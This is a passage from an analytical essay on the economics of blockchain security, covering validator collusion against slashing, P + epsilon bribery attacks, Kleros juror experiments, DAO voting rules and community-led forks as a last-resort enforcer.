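No such coalition exists at the outset, and slashing is supposed to stop one from forming because validators would incriminate themselves by looking for accomplices. Chung and Liu-Zhang reply that validators can find accomplices before they sign conflicting blocks. Each willing validator declares before a deadline that it would join an attack, which the standard rule doesn't punish because it applies to conflicting signatures. If the willing validators fall short of the monopoly threshold at the deadline, nothing happens. If they reach it, they sign both blocks, keep every penalty against a member out of the ledger, and withdraw their stakes. Unlike a bribery contract, the scheme doesn't need an outsider to pay them, because it only reveals who was already willing.

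In the model, validators are either honest and always follow the protocol, or rational and do whatever earns them the most. Validators know their own type but not anyone else's. A successful attack gives each coalition member an arbitrarily small gain ε. A member loses its stake s if a penalty against it executes or if it fails to withdraw in time. The table shows what a rational validator earns when all other rational validators follow the scheme.

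| | Rational validators together are below the threshold | Rational validators together are at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Declares and follows the scheme | 0 | ε |
| Behaves honestly | 0 | 0 |

Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that every rational validator following the scheme is an equilibrium. Below the threshold, no validator can set off the attack by changing its own behaviour, so none can earn more than 0. At or above the threshold, each member already earns ε, the most possible in the model. The result holds for every possible mix of types, so no rational validator would regret its choice after learning the others' types.

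The stake s does not appear in the table. eth2book describes slashing as putting a well-determined price on undoing finality, but members of this coalition never pay it. In the earlier example of 1,000 validators with 500,000 dollars each, suppose that 667 reach the threshold and steal 1 million dollars, or about 1,500 each. By the usual reckoning, they have put more than 333 million dollars at risk to steal 1 million. In this equilibrium they risk none of their stake, so doubling it would not change their payoffs.

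A protocol could try to punish validators for making these declarations. Chung and Liu-Zhang respond with a version in which validators declare through anonymous accounts, with a deposit that makes it unprofitable to pose as several validators. Nobody can tell which validator owns which account, so a rule that took a validator's stake on the evidence of a declaration could also punish an honest validator.

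### Paying informers

The bounty for reporting cheats might tempt a member of the coalition to inform on the others, but it is paid only if the penalty executes, and a coalition that still has enough votes will block the penalty. An informer can expect to collect mainly when its own defection leaves the coalition with too few votes to do so.

Chung and Liu-Zhang close this gap by making each member lock up a separate deposit, which it forfeits if any member loses stake. The deposit must be at least as large as all the rewards its owner could earn by informing on every other validator. Informing then brings no net gain, so following the scheme is an equilibrium again.

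This requirement is much harder to meet than it sounds. If an informer receives 5% of each confiscated stake, or 25,000 dollars in the example, informing on 999 others would bring in about 25 million dollars. Each member would have to deposit that much to join a conspiracy that pays 1,500 dollars. The 667 members would lock up almost 17 billion dollars, about 33 times all the stake in the system. The model permits this because members get the money back and tying it up costs them nothing. With a reward of 0.1%, the deposit falls to about the size of one stake, which is more plausible. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that their deposit is sufficient, but they don't prove that a smaller one would fail. Still, generous rewards could make a conspiracy much harder to finance than the theorem alone suggests.

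### Would validators choose to attack?

The game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, as in the bribery model of Karakostas and colleagues. If all the others stay honest, a validator that declares its willingness to collude earns 0, the same as if it kept quiet. Universal honesty is therefore an equilibrium, as long as no single validator reaches the threshold alone. The theorem doesn't show which equilibrium is more likely.

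The model gives validators little reason to stay honest, because a validator who alone declares a willingness to attack faces no penalty. Outside the model, a company that publicly offered to attack a ledger might lose its customers or face prosecution, and even a small expected loss would give it a reason to stay silent. Anonymous accounts would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The conspirators also have to rely on one another. If some declare as a trap and then refuse to sign, the rest may be too weak to suppress the evidence they have produced. Members can also free-ride. In the basic version, each member gains ε even if it leaves the signing to others, so a member whose signature isn't needed gains nothing by signing. The version with deposits addresses this by returning the money only to members who have signed both blocks. The punishment pools also deal with free-riding by having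 members commit money in advance.

Chung and Liu-Zhang do not account for a fall in the token's price. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the fall after a successful attack costs every validator 1 million dollars. If the threshold is 667 and exactly 667 validators declare, any one of them can prevent the attack by staying out, giving up 1,500 dollars to avoid losing 1 million, so the attack is no longer an equilibrium. But if 668 declare, no single member can prevent it. Each loses 1 million dollars either way and is 1,500 dollars better off inside the coalition, even though its members together lose 668 million dollars to steal 1 million.

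Damage that everyone shares is a poor deterrent for the same reason that a shared benefit is a poor motive to contribute. But the damage matters for the choice between equilibria, since all the validators would be far better off if everyone stayed honest. Validators who foresee it have a good reason to settle on honesty, although the theorem alone doesn't provide that reason.

The model also assumes that members can withdraw in time. They recover their stakes when the current committee's term ends, and the coalition controls the ledger until then. Real blockchains impose long waits so that departing validators can still be penalized. Cosmos' *ADR 005 Cryptographic Equivocation Verification* (2023), a design document, describes a three-week wait and a slashing vote that took two weeks, which left one week after an offence to submit the case. A coalition would still control the votes during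 a longer wait, but its members would have to suppress evidence on two finalized histories for weeks in full view of users, who may turn to remedies outside the protocol.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealized and don't present it as a deployable attack. The construction refutes the claim that a large stake alone guarantees security, but it gives little indication of how likely an attack is.

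### Punishing the attacker and nobody else

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Eric Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden start instead with an attacker who already controls a given share of the stake and ask when a protocol can make an attack costly.

They focus on what happens after an attack because preparing one can be cheap. An attacker who buys stake can sell it again, so the main cost is the return the money could have earned in the meantime. Two-thirds of the stake in the 1,000-validator example is worth about 333 million dollars, but at an interest rate of 4% a year, holding it costs only about 37,000 dollars a day. If the attacker loses nothing afterwards, a theft of 1 million dollars easily covers that.

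Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, expected the market to punish attackers, since an attack would ruin the value of the attacker's own coins. Budish and his co-authors consider the evidence for such price crashes weak. Bitcoin's defenders now point to another threat. Bitcoin miners, who do the work of validators, use specialised machines instead of deposits, and the community could make those machines useless by changing the mining algorithm. Budish and his co-authors call either punishment "scorched earth" because it would hurt honest owners of coins or machines as much as the attacker. Slashing is meant to be more targeted, taking only the attacker's stake.

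They formalize that promise by defining a protocol as "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it meets two conditions when market prices stay fixed. First, honest participants must always be able to recover everything they invested. Second, after any attack that leaves honest participants with conflicting histories, the attackers must eventually become unable to recover everything they invested.

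Whether a protocol can meet this standard depends on the network and the attacker's share of the resources. The table gives the thresholds for the usual case, in which a protocol must keep running when less than a third of the stake is faulty (less than half in the first row).

| Conditions | A protocol can prevent conflicting histories | A protocol can guarantee targeted punishment | No protocol can guarantee targeted punishment |
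|---|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may go offline | Below 1/2 | No such range | 1/2 or more |
| Honest participants stay online, but messages may be delayed without limit | Below 1/3 | No such range | 1/3 or more |
| Honest participants stay online, and messages arrive within a known time | Below 1/3 | From 1/3 to just under 2/3 | 2/3 or more |

When honest participants may go offline, punishment is difficult because the guilty can look exactly like the innocent. Two groups with equal resources might each build their own history and claim never to have heard from the other. One group is lying, but a newcomer who later receives both sets of messages can't tell which. Any rule that punished the liars would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

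If everyone stays online but messages can take arbitrarily long, attackers can escape punishment because honest validators may detect the attack too late. For example, an attacker and two honest groups might each hold a third of the stake, while the honest groups temporarily can't reach each other. The attacker helps each group finalize a different history and then sells its stake. By the time the honest groups discover the conflict, the attacker has no stake left to confiscate, and a collapse in the token's price can no longer hurt it.

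### Taking the defendants off the jury

The last row of the table allows for slashing, and *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* includes a protocol that uses it. The protocol assumes that honest validators can all reach one another within a known time, perhaps days or weeks, using other channels if necessary. It locks up stake for longer than that and adds a third round of voting so that proof of guilt reaches every honest validator before the attacker can leave. The honest validators then stop voting on ordinary blocks and run a separate procedure to agree on a new starting block, in which the guilty have lost their stakes.

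This procedure avoids relying on the accused to enforce their own punishment, because the validators proven guilty have no say in certifying the result. Suppose attackers hold 60% of the stake. The proof covers at least a third of all stake, so confiscation leaves them with at most 27% of the original total. The honest validators still have 40%, a clear majority of what remains. Attackers who started with 70% could have kept about 37%, against 30% for the honest validators, and could have finalized their blocks without any honest votes.

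Even when the punishment works, it is only partial. Attackers need to sign conflicting blocks with only a third of all stake, and can avoid doing so with the rest of their holdings. An attacker with exactly a third can lose everything, but one with 60% can keep 44% of what it had, and one just below two-thirds can keep almost half. The guaranteed loss is a third of all stake, the same as in Kannan and Deb's bound.

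Designers can raise the upper limit of two-thirds, but only by letting the protocol stop running when a smaller share of the stake is faulty. For example, a protocol that has to keep running only when less than 10% of the stake is faulty can guarantee punishment for attackers with up to 90%. Validators with just over 10% might then be able to halt it.

An attacker that keeps part of its stake can also attack again. In *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) studied how often this can happen when a protocol recovers automatically. An attacker with less than five-ninths of the validators can break the ledger's consistency at most once, and one with less than two-thirds can break it at most twice. The first threshold is five-ninths because an attacker that starts with that share and loses a third of the total to confiscation still holds a third of what remains, which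 is enough for another attack. Each recovery cancels only transactions that became final within twice the maximum delay. Once attackers hold more than two-thirds, no protocol can limit both the number of breaks and how far back they reach.

*From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) uses the same kind of recovery and briefly argues that it is safe for innocent validators. A validator that follows the rules never signs conflicting histories, so no proof against it can exist.

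### How much honesty slashing needs

The automatic-penalty view therefore holds for attackers with between one-third and two-thirds of the stake, provided that honest validators stay online and can reach one another before the attacker withdraws its stake. Ethereum has features that help meet these conditions, including long waits for withdrawal and penalties for inactivity, but it lacks the automatic recovery. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, the community would have to agree outside the protocol on which of two finalized histories to follow, even if the attacker had only 34% of the stake. Slashing is also still useful for making operators careful, as Chung and Liu-Zhang accept. A common cause of slashing is an operator running the same key on two machines by mistake.

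Everything in the middle range depends on honest owners holding more than a third of the stake, and Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden say they don't try to explain why anyone would be honest. Chung and Liu-Zhang's rational validators would all join a coalition they expected to succeed. To stop it, owners of more than a third of the stake must turn down a gain that carries no risk of a penalty, and then take part in the recovery. Unlike the punishers in the laboratory, they don't have to pursue anyone or pay to impose fines, but each of them gives up ε for the benefit of everyone who uses the ledger. If ε is 1,500 dollars, a modest scruple or a slight fear of the law may be enough to make them refuse it, but a larger prize would require more public spirit.

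## The case that smart contracts help colluders more than enforcers

Bribes are also hard to enforce. A briber who pays in advance may get nothing for the money, a validator who delivers first may never be paid, and neither can go to court. The free rider in the four-player example could bribe the would-be punishers only if they trusted him to pay and he trusted them not to punish him.

A smart contract can replace trust between a briber and a validator by holding the briber's money and releasing it to anyone who proves they did what the briber asked. The proof may be the same kind of evidence that slashing uses, because a validator's signature on the wrong block shows that the validator delivered. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fair exchange of bribe for service is impossible without a trusted third party,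 and uses a contract as that party.

On this view, credible commitment can help colluders as well as enforcers. Sun and colleagues wanted to give AI agents a way to make binding promises, but a tool that can guarantee a penalty can also guarantee a bribe. Colluders may even gain more than enforcers, because they previously had only each other's word to rely on, while enforcers already had courts and police.

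### The P + epsilon attack

The best-known example is an idea of Andrew Miller's. *The P + epsilon Attack*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2015), applies it to SchellingCoin, a proposed system for bringing facts about the outside world onto a blockchain. Voters say whether a statement is true or false. Those who vote with the majority receive a reward P, and the rest receive nothing. Each voter has a reason to tell the truth as long as they expect the others to.

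Suppose the statement is false and an attacker wants the system to record it as true. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small amount, ε, to everyone who votes "true", but only if "false" wins. The table shows what one voter earns, assuming their vote doesn't decide the result.

| | Majority votes "false" | Majority votes "true" |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, votes "false" | P | 0 |
| No bribe, votes "true" | 0 | P |
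| Bribe on offer, votes "false" | P | 0 |
| Bribe on offer, votes "true" | P + ε | P |

Once the bribe is on offer, voting "true" pays more whichever way the majority votes. Selfish voters therefore all vote "true", so the attack succeeds and the attacker owes no bribes. Even voters who are sure the attack will fail have a reason to join it, because the attacker will pay them if it does.

With 1,001 voters, a reward of 10 dollars and an ε of 1 dollar, a failed attack would cost at most 5,500 dollars, since no more than 500 voters can be on the losing side. The attacker must show that this money exists but expects to keep it. Kannan and Deb's briber used almost the same method, also promising to pay well only if the attack failed.

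The attack works only if voters believe the attacker's promise. Buterin suggests that a contract, the attacker's reputation or a trusted escrow provider could make it believable. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) states the same condition for a related scheme to bribe miners.

Buterin also extends the attack to blockchains that rely on mining. Miners choose between two versions of the ledger and earn 25 coins per block if their version wins. If an attacker promises 25.01 coins to those who mine on the attacker's version and lose, every selfish miner joins. In his example, the attacker steals from many victims at once, so no single victim has a strong reason to fight back. Opposing the attack becomes a public good, so the bribe works best when the second-order free-rider problem is most severe.

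### Judging the judges

In one proposed repair, voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the round before. To be paid, a voter must give the right answer and reward the right people from the previous round. This is a chain of higher-order punishment like the one in the first section. An attacker who wants to corrupt round 1 for free would have to corrupt every later round too, so the money needed to back the promise seems to have no limit.

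Buterin finds two flaws. First, the attacker can buy one distant round outright. Suppose the attacker pays all 1,001 voters in round 50 the full 11 dollars, whoever wins, at a cost of about 11,000 dollars. Those voters will reward the people who sided with the attacker in round 49. Voters in round 49 foresee this and side with the attacker, which gives voters in round 48 a reason to do the same, and so on back to round 1. The same expectations that can keep voters honest can therefore corrupt them. Once the attacker has paid the high price of one round, corrupting all the earlier rounds costs little more, even if there are thousands.

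The other flaw is that people value distant rewards less than immediate ones. If interest is 1% per round, an endless series of $10 rewards is worth $1,000 today. A system could get about the same protection by requiring a $1,000 deposit from each voter. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a rule that makes the losing side forfeit more of its deposits the closer the vote is, and all of them when the vote is nearly tied. The attacker must then promise to cover deposits as well as rewards, which raises the sum at risk in the example from $5,500 to about $505,000.

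An attacker who wins still pays nothing, however large the deposits are. But larger deposits exclude attackers who can't raise the money and deter those who aren't confident of success, and Buterin thinks it may be reasonable to assume that nobody rich enough will try.

### Split votes and counter-bribes

Voters could also try to take the attacker's money. If 501 of them vote "true" and 500 vote "false", the truth wins and the attacker owes 5,500 dollars. As a group, the voters do best when they defeat the attack this narrowly. However, each of them would rather be among the 500 who collect the bribe, and if too many vote "false" to get it, the attack succeeds. Buterin concludes that even an agreement to vote at random, with the odds slightly favouring the truth, would break down, because a voter who prefers the bribe at all should vote "false" every time.

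A smart contract could enforce an agreement to collude. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* describes an arrangement in which voters lock up deposits and lose them if they don't vote as assigned. If such contracts work equally well for either side, defenders can use them too, though they have to organise first.

Another defence is to outbid the attacker. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers a victim who makes the same kind of promise for the opposite result. The winner of this auction pays nothing, but the loser may owe bribes to nearly half the voters, so an attacker who doesn't know how rich the potential victims are takes a serious risk. One reply to the post cites as a precedent the takeover battle between the American oil companies Unocal and Mesa Petroleum, in which both sides reportedly made such offers to shareholders.

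The post treats the victims as a single party with as much to lose as the attacker has to gain. But if thousands of people each stand to lose a little, each would prefer that somebody else fund the counter-bribe. Buterin's attacker chose to rob many people at once for this reason.

### What jurors did with a guaranteed bribe

Buterin allows that the attack may fail in practice. He suggests that mining may have survived because there is enough altruism to leave attackers unsure of success. He adds that anyone who relies on altruism here must also accept it as a defence of simple proof-of-stake systems. He therefore concedes that some altruism is needed.

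Some evidence comes from Kleros, an online arbitration system on Ethereum in which randomly chosen jurors settle disputes. Jurors earn a fee only if they agree with the final ruling. The losing party can appeal to a larger panel, so appeals work somewhat like the chain of judging rounds. In a trial, jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed "doge", the dog of an internet meme. Attackers submitted pictures of cats and offered jurors P + epsilon bribes through smart contracts.

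The appeals made these bribes harder to fund. If everyone else on a panel takes the bribe and a later panel overturns the decision, the one honest juror collects all the others' lost deposits. An attacker has to match that prize for every juror. With deposits of 1 unit, the bribe is 9 units for each juror on a panel of 10 (90 in total), but 99 units for each juror on a panel of 100 (9,900 in total). In one dispute, the attacker avoided this expense by offering to pay only the jurors on whichever panel turned out to be last.

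The attackers got 33 of 163 votes, about 20%, when the bribe was guaranteed. According to the theory, nearly everyone should have accepted the bribe. Kleros suggests that the jurors wanted the project to succeed, that the offer was hard to understand, or that they suspected a trapdoor in the attacker's code. Several jurors said the bribes were too small. One attack won the first two rounds, but a community member appealed, and the attacker lost 14 to 0 in a third round without a bribe.

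This is encouraging, but it comes from the company that runs the system, and the jurors who had put down deposits used only 49 addresses. Most jurors who faced several bribes always accepted or always refused, so the 163 votes reflect far fewer independent decisions. The guarantee also doesn't seem to have helped the attackers much. In earlier rounds of the dispute with the last-panel offer, when jurors couldn't be sure the bribe would apply to them, the attacker won 30 of 99 votes, a higher share than in the guaranteed rounds. But Kleros reports that bribes promised without a contract bought few votes, as one would expect if distrust limits corruption.

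### Buying an acquittal

A bribe of this kind can also stop a punishment. *Collusion-Proof Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Braun and Haeusle, 2023) studies online organizations whose members vote in proportion to the tokens they own. A contractor for the organization has posted a deposit and then cheated. The members all know the contractor is guilty and vote on whether to confiscate the deposit. Conviction requires at least half the votes.

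In a hypothetical case, 1,000 members each own tokens worth 10,000 dollars. The deposit is 100,000 dollars, and acquitting a guilty contractor would reduce the tokens' value by 20%, or 2,000 dollars per member. The contractor offers 1 dollar for each vote to acquit, plus 2,000 dollars if that vote decides the result. The table shows how a member fares.

| | The others convict anyway | This vote decides | The others acquit anyway |
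|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to convict | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Votes to acquit, no bribe | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Votes to acquit, with bribe | 1 | 1 | −1,999 |

With the bribe, voting to acquit leaves a member 1 dollar better off in every column. All 1,000 members therefore acquit, and the contractor pays 1,000 dollars to save a deposit of 100,000, while the members lose 2 million dollars between them. The bribe covers all of h, the voter's share of the damage in the refusal condition from the first section, only if a member's vote is decisive, which never happens because everyone votes the same way.

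Fining members who vote with the minority doesn't help, because the contractor can promise to refund the fine as well. It also encourages members to vote for whatever they expect to win. Braun and Haeusle propose two other voting rules:

- *Masked voting* publishes the result but hides individual votes. The contractor can no longer reward a particular vote and has to compensate members with half of all the tokens for their losses. In the example, this costs about 1 million dollars, so the contractor would rather lose the deposit. The rule works only if members can't prove to the contractor how they voted.
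- *Stochastic voting* draws one vote at random, with a chance proportional to the voter's tokens, and lets it decide. A member's influence then no longer depends on what the others do. With 1,000 equal members this still fails, because the contractor needs to pay only the member whose vote is drawn, about 2,000 dollars. If ten members held a tenth of the tokens each, an acquittal would cost each of them 200,000 dollars, and bribing the one whose vote is drawn would cost more than the deposit is worth.

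Under ordinary majority voting, the same ten large owners could be bribed for 1 dollar each, so concentrated ownership protects the organization only when combined with the random draw. Relying on concentrated ownership is awkward for a system meant to spread power widely, and Braun and Haeusle acknowledge that large owners might exploit small ones. The protection also requires voters to have their own money at stake. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) covers bribes to delegates, who vote with other people's tokens and don't suffer when the price falls. Delegates may be cheaper to bribe for that reason, although they risk their reputations and possibly prosecution.

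One advantage of wide ownership is that a briber has to find and contact more people. Braun and Haeusle show that these search costs can be enough to prevent bribery in a large organization, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) notes that bribing a dispersed electorate takes large-scale coordination. But the advantage shrinks if bribers can publish offers in a place that everyone's software checks.

Braun and Haeusle's problem arises where members have to judge guilt, and they say it would disappear if software could detect and punish misconduct with complete reliability. Slashing comes close to this for double signing, but validators still have to vote for the block that contains the penalty. They sign those votes, so a briber can check them just as the contractor checks the members' votes.

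### An outside funder

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea directly to validators. An outsider, called the magnate, plans to spend the same coins twice and offers the validators a share of the profit, whereas in Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme the validators attacked for whatever they could steal together. The magnate makes the offer through a contract on another blockchain and doesn't need to control any part of the one under attack.

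Validators that join the contract lock up a deposit. If their combined voting power is too small for the attack, they carry on honestly and later get their deposits back. If it is large enough, the contract instructs them to attack, and those that comply get their deposits back with a share of the prize. A validator that joins therefore never earns less than one that stays honest, and it earns more if the attack goes ahead. Universal honesty remains an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a validator loses nothing by joining.

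The deposit has to be larger than anything a member could gain by disobeying. If the attack pays $5,000 and the worst penalty on the blockchain is $500,000, Zhang and colleagues' formula requires a deposit of just over $505,000. As in Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme with informers, a validator needs a lot of spare capital to take part.

On Ethereum, the contract would also withhold payment from any member that votes for a block containing evidence against another member. This is second-order punishment, because it penalizes members for helping to punish others. The fund in the 2010 model used second-order punishment to keep its members paying, but here it protects the cheats.

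But the magnate's contract needs enforcers too. Zhang and colleagues assume that the other blockchain doesn't depend on the self-interest of its validators, and that it receives perfect information about the attack. If its validators were as corruptible as the ones under attack, somebody could bribe them to withhold the payments. The argument therefore shows that honest enforcers on one blockchain can end up serving conspirators on another, but it doesn't show that bribery can work without honest enforcers.

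Zhang and colleagues knew of no major cryptocurrency that had suffered such an attack. They suggest that making every validator aware of the offer may be too hard, that validators fear a collapse in the token's price (which the model leaves out), or that some validators are altruistic. They conclude that a secure blockchain needs some validators who stay honest at a loss, or the threat of prosecution.

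### Three markets for Ethereum's validators

A validator can also sell its cooperation without breaking any rule that slashing punishes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues designed and tested three bribery contracts for Ethereum, none of which requires a slashable offence. The term q × s in the refusal condition is then zero, even if every penalty works perfectly.

| What the briber buys | Effect | Estimated price |
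|---|---|---|
| Votes for a rival to a recent block | Reverses the block before it becomes final | Less than 0.09 ETH in total, about 334 dollars |
| Validators' departure | Increases the briber's share of the remaining stake | 9.23 ETH per validator, about 41,000 dollars |
| Influence over the random choice of future block proposers | Gives the buyer more than a fair share of blocks | Set by auction |

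The first price is so low because a validator earns very little for a single vote, and the briber only has to offer more than that. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues use this price to dispute the belief that Ethereum's security is worth its entire stake, about 115 billion dollars at the time. They accept that figure only for long-term takeovers.

The low price depends on how many validators would accept a bribe. By Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' formula, a briber with 20% of the stake succeeds only if validators holding about 42% of the remaining stake will accept any profitable bribe, and only if the briber is due to propose two blocks in a row. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues don't estimate how many validators would accept, and they offer no game-theoretic model of the bribery market. A validator that weighed the damage to its reputation or to the value of its stake might ask for far more than the reward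 for one vote.

The paper puts the price of a validator's departure at 9.23 ETH, roughly the rewards the validator would give up over nine years, discounted at 8% a year. It calls this an accessible amount for a motivated attacker, but an attacker would need many departures. In its example, Ethereum's largest staking group wants to raise its share of the stake from 23.9% to a third, enough to threaten the network's ability to finalize blocks. The group would have to pay nearly 318,000 validators to leave, at a total cost of about 13 billion dollars. Its higher staking rewards wouldn't cover this, so it would need a further profit of more than 250,000 ETH a year, or roughly 1.1 billion dollars, from elsewhere. The analysis also treats all selfish validators as identical and ignores the queue to leave. The design doesn't stop a validator from taking the money and rejoining under a new address.

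The third market exists because the last validators to contribute to Ethereum's random number can each publish or withhold their contribution. Someone who controls three of these final turns can choose among eight outcomes and sell that choice to the highest bidder. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues leave the study of this market's incentives to other researchers.

They expect such markets to become routine, with standard contracts that validators' software monitors constantly and accepts whenever the bribe is large enough. That would remove the search costs that protect large groups, and validators would not have to decide on each bribe themselves. Among the defences they list, finalizing blocks almost immediately would close the market for reversals, and a random number that nobody can influence would close the auction. Making departing validators wait longer to recover their stake would make leaving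 more expensive. Higher rewards for honest work would raise the price of every bribe, but funding them would probably require issuing more currency, at the expense of everyone who holds it.

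## The case that community judgement ends the regress

Even if a bribe corrupts nearly every validator, the ledger's users can abandon the version that the colluders control and continue with another in which the colluders have no stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang think this response, known as social slashing, may be the only effective recourse after a large attack, because it brings in an enforcer that the attackers don't control.

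Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, explains why the enforcer has to come from outside. Suppose that voters must report whether A or B is true, and 80% vote for B. In one case, B is true and they are honest. In another, A is true and they have been bribed. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on votes that rewards the honest majority must also reward the bribed one. People who can check the facts for themselves, or who have heard about the bribe, can tell the two cases apart.

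Double signing is easier to handle because the signatures prove guilt. Buterin adds that users' software would still need a rule to reject any version of the ledger that leaves out such evidence for too long. Colluders could still finalize blocks without the evidence, but users would ignore those blocks. A computer can apply this rule on its own only if it was online when the evidence appeared, and one that connects later has to rely on somebody's account of what happened.

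### Raising the alarm

In its pure form, Buterin's proposal splits the system into two copies whenever voters disagree, and users choose the copy they prefer. That would give users far too many decisions, so he keeps ordinary voting and uses the split as a last resort. His example is SchellingCoin, the voting system that the P + epsilon attack corrupts, where P is again the normal reward for voting with the majority.

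1. Voters answer a question. Those in the majority earn P and the rest earn nothing, but everyone's deposit stays frozen for an hour.
2. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can raise an alarm by putting down a deposit of 50P.
3. The system splits into two copies, one for each answer, and each copy has its own currency.
4. On the copy that keeps the original answer, the person who raised the alarm loses the deposit. On the other copy, that person gets back twice the deposit, at the expense of those who voted for the original answer.
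5. On each copy, voters who gave that copy's answer earn 5P, and those who gave the other answer lose 10P.
6. Users decide which copy to keep using.

The table shows what one voter earns if A is true and users quickly abandon the false copy.

| | Votes A | Votes B | Votes against the majority and raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote A, no other alarm | P | 0 | −60P |
| Most others vote B, no other alarm | 0 | P | 55P |
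| Most others vote B, someone else also raises the alarm | 5P | −10P | 5P plus a share of 50P |

A voter who raises a justified alarm earns 50P on the deposit and 5P for the correct vote. A voter who raises a false alarm loses the deposit and another 10P for the wrong vote. If P is 10 dollars, the voter gains 550 dollars or loses 600. Raising the alarm is the best choice for a voter who expects the others to lie, and voting truthfully is best for one who expects them to be truthful. Voting B is never the best choice, so everyone votes A.

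The scheme also deals with free riding. A truthful voter earns 5P by leaving the alarm to somebody else, but earns more by raising it too. The P + epsilon attack is also no longer free. A voter who expects an alarm expects to lose 10P by voting B instead of earning 5P, so a bribe has to exceed 15P, or 150 dollars. Buying 501 of the 1,001 votes in the earlier example would cost more than 75,000 dollars, and the attacker would win only on a copy that nobody uses.

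All of this depends on users quickly dropping the false copy, an assumption Buterin himself calls "maximally generous". If they keep the false copy and drop the true one, a voter who raises a justified alarm loses 60P. On these payoffs, a voter facing a false majority gains by raising the alarm only if users have more than about a 53% chance of choosing correctly. If users are likely to choose the false copy, the same rewards encourage false alarms against honest majorities.

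### Who pays for a fork

Punishing validators in this way means replacing the ledger they control. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) reports that defenders of Bitcoin told him their community would respond to a major attack by restarting the ledger from just before it, keeping the transactions that looked valid and perhaps cancelling the attacker's other coins. The community might also change the mining algorithm. Such a change is a hard fork, so old software rejects the new blocks. Both versions survive unless nearly everyone switches, as *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (2026) points out.

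That paper identifies four groups as central to some contested forks: developers, miners, exchanges and similar businesses, and users who run their own software. On a proof-of-stake ledger, validators take the place of miners. Acting would place a burden on each group, and each might wait for the others to act instead.

| Group | What acting may cost | Whom it may wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Investigating the attack, writing new software and taking the blame for mistakes | Another development team |
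| Exchanges and large merchants | Suspending business and facing claims from customers who preferred the other version | A larger competitor |
| Honest validators | Income on the attackers' version, and wasted effort if the fork fails | Exchanges and users |
| Ordinary users | Time spent checking claims and updating software, and perhaps payments received since the attack | Everybody else |

Ordinary users have the least reason to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million users each keep 1,000 dollars on the ledger and will lose it all if the attackers win. Checking what happened and switching takes effort that each user values at 20 dollars. If one user's choice has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, that user's expected benefit from acting is a tenth of a cent. Many will leave the judgement to somebody else. *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus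 Evolution* (2023) notes that those who run full copies of the software can adopt changes on behalf of the users connected to them, and users who disagree can connect elsewhere. This reduces the effort a fork requires, but it also means that fewer people do the judging.

Augur, a prediction market, splits into parallel "universes" when bettors disagree about an outcome, and holders of its token, REP, choose between them, as The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* explains. The Defiant's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* covers a plan to trigger such a fork, in which those who deposit tokens to start it lose them, and so bear the cost of something that may benefit every holder. REP's price rose by more than 50% in the week of the news, so a contributor with many other REP tokens could still have come out ahead.

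Augur also penalizes token holders who wait too long. They have 60 days to move their tokens to the version they believe is true, and any tokens they don't move are stuck in the old one. This penalizes second-order free riding only when it is visible, since a holder can still avoid the work of judging by copying the most popular choice.

### Following the crowd in one's own interest

Defenders of community judgement can reply that most people only need to copy others. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (2019) describes a model that treats the choice between forks as a coordination game, in which a user's payoff depends on how many others choose the same version. A user with 1,000 dollars at stake will spend 20 dollars to switch if they expect most others to leave the attackers' version. Doing nothing would leave that user worse off, whereas in the public goods game the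 bystander ended up 4 units ahead of the punisher.

Somebody still has to act first, and large owners have a selfish reason to do so. An exchange with $50 million on the ledger would gain by spending $100,000 on an investigation if that raised the chance of the right outcome by more than 0.2 percentage points. After a blatant theft, users also have an obvious version of the ledger to agree on, the one without the theft.

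The threat of a fork may also deter validators even if the community isn't certain to act, and the community faces the disruption of a fork only if the threat fails. In the first section's example, a validator with a stake of 500,000 dollars would accept any bribe above 10,000 dollars if the attackers could block every penalty. If the validator believed there was a 50% chance that the community would confiscate its stake anyway, and that the token would keep its value, the bribe would have to exceed 260,000 dollars.

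This is a strong reply, and it removes most of the sacrifice for most people. But a coordination game can settle on the wrong answer. If users expect everyone else to stay on the attackers' version, each has a reason to stay too. In a simulation in *Blockchain Governance* (2020), splitting the community through a hard fork lowered its payoff, which gives people a reason to put up with a bad ledger to stay together. Buterin gets a single equilibrium among the voters by assuming users have already solved their own coordination problem.

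The right version is also less obvious when the offence leaves no proof, as with censorship, or when people disagree about what counts as an offence. In 2016 Ethereum's community split over whether to reverse a large theft from an investment fund called The DAO. The Ethereum Foundation had promised to follow the community's consensus. Buterin (2016) said in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation had looked at an online vote called carbonvote and at which version applications and other services had adopted. It put its resources behind the forked version, which reversed the theft. Others kept the original version going as Ethereum Classic. Someone therefore had to decide what the consensus was, and the losing side didn't have to accept the result.

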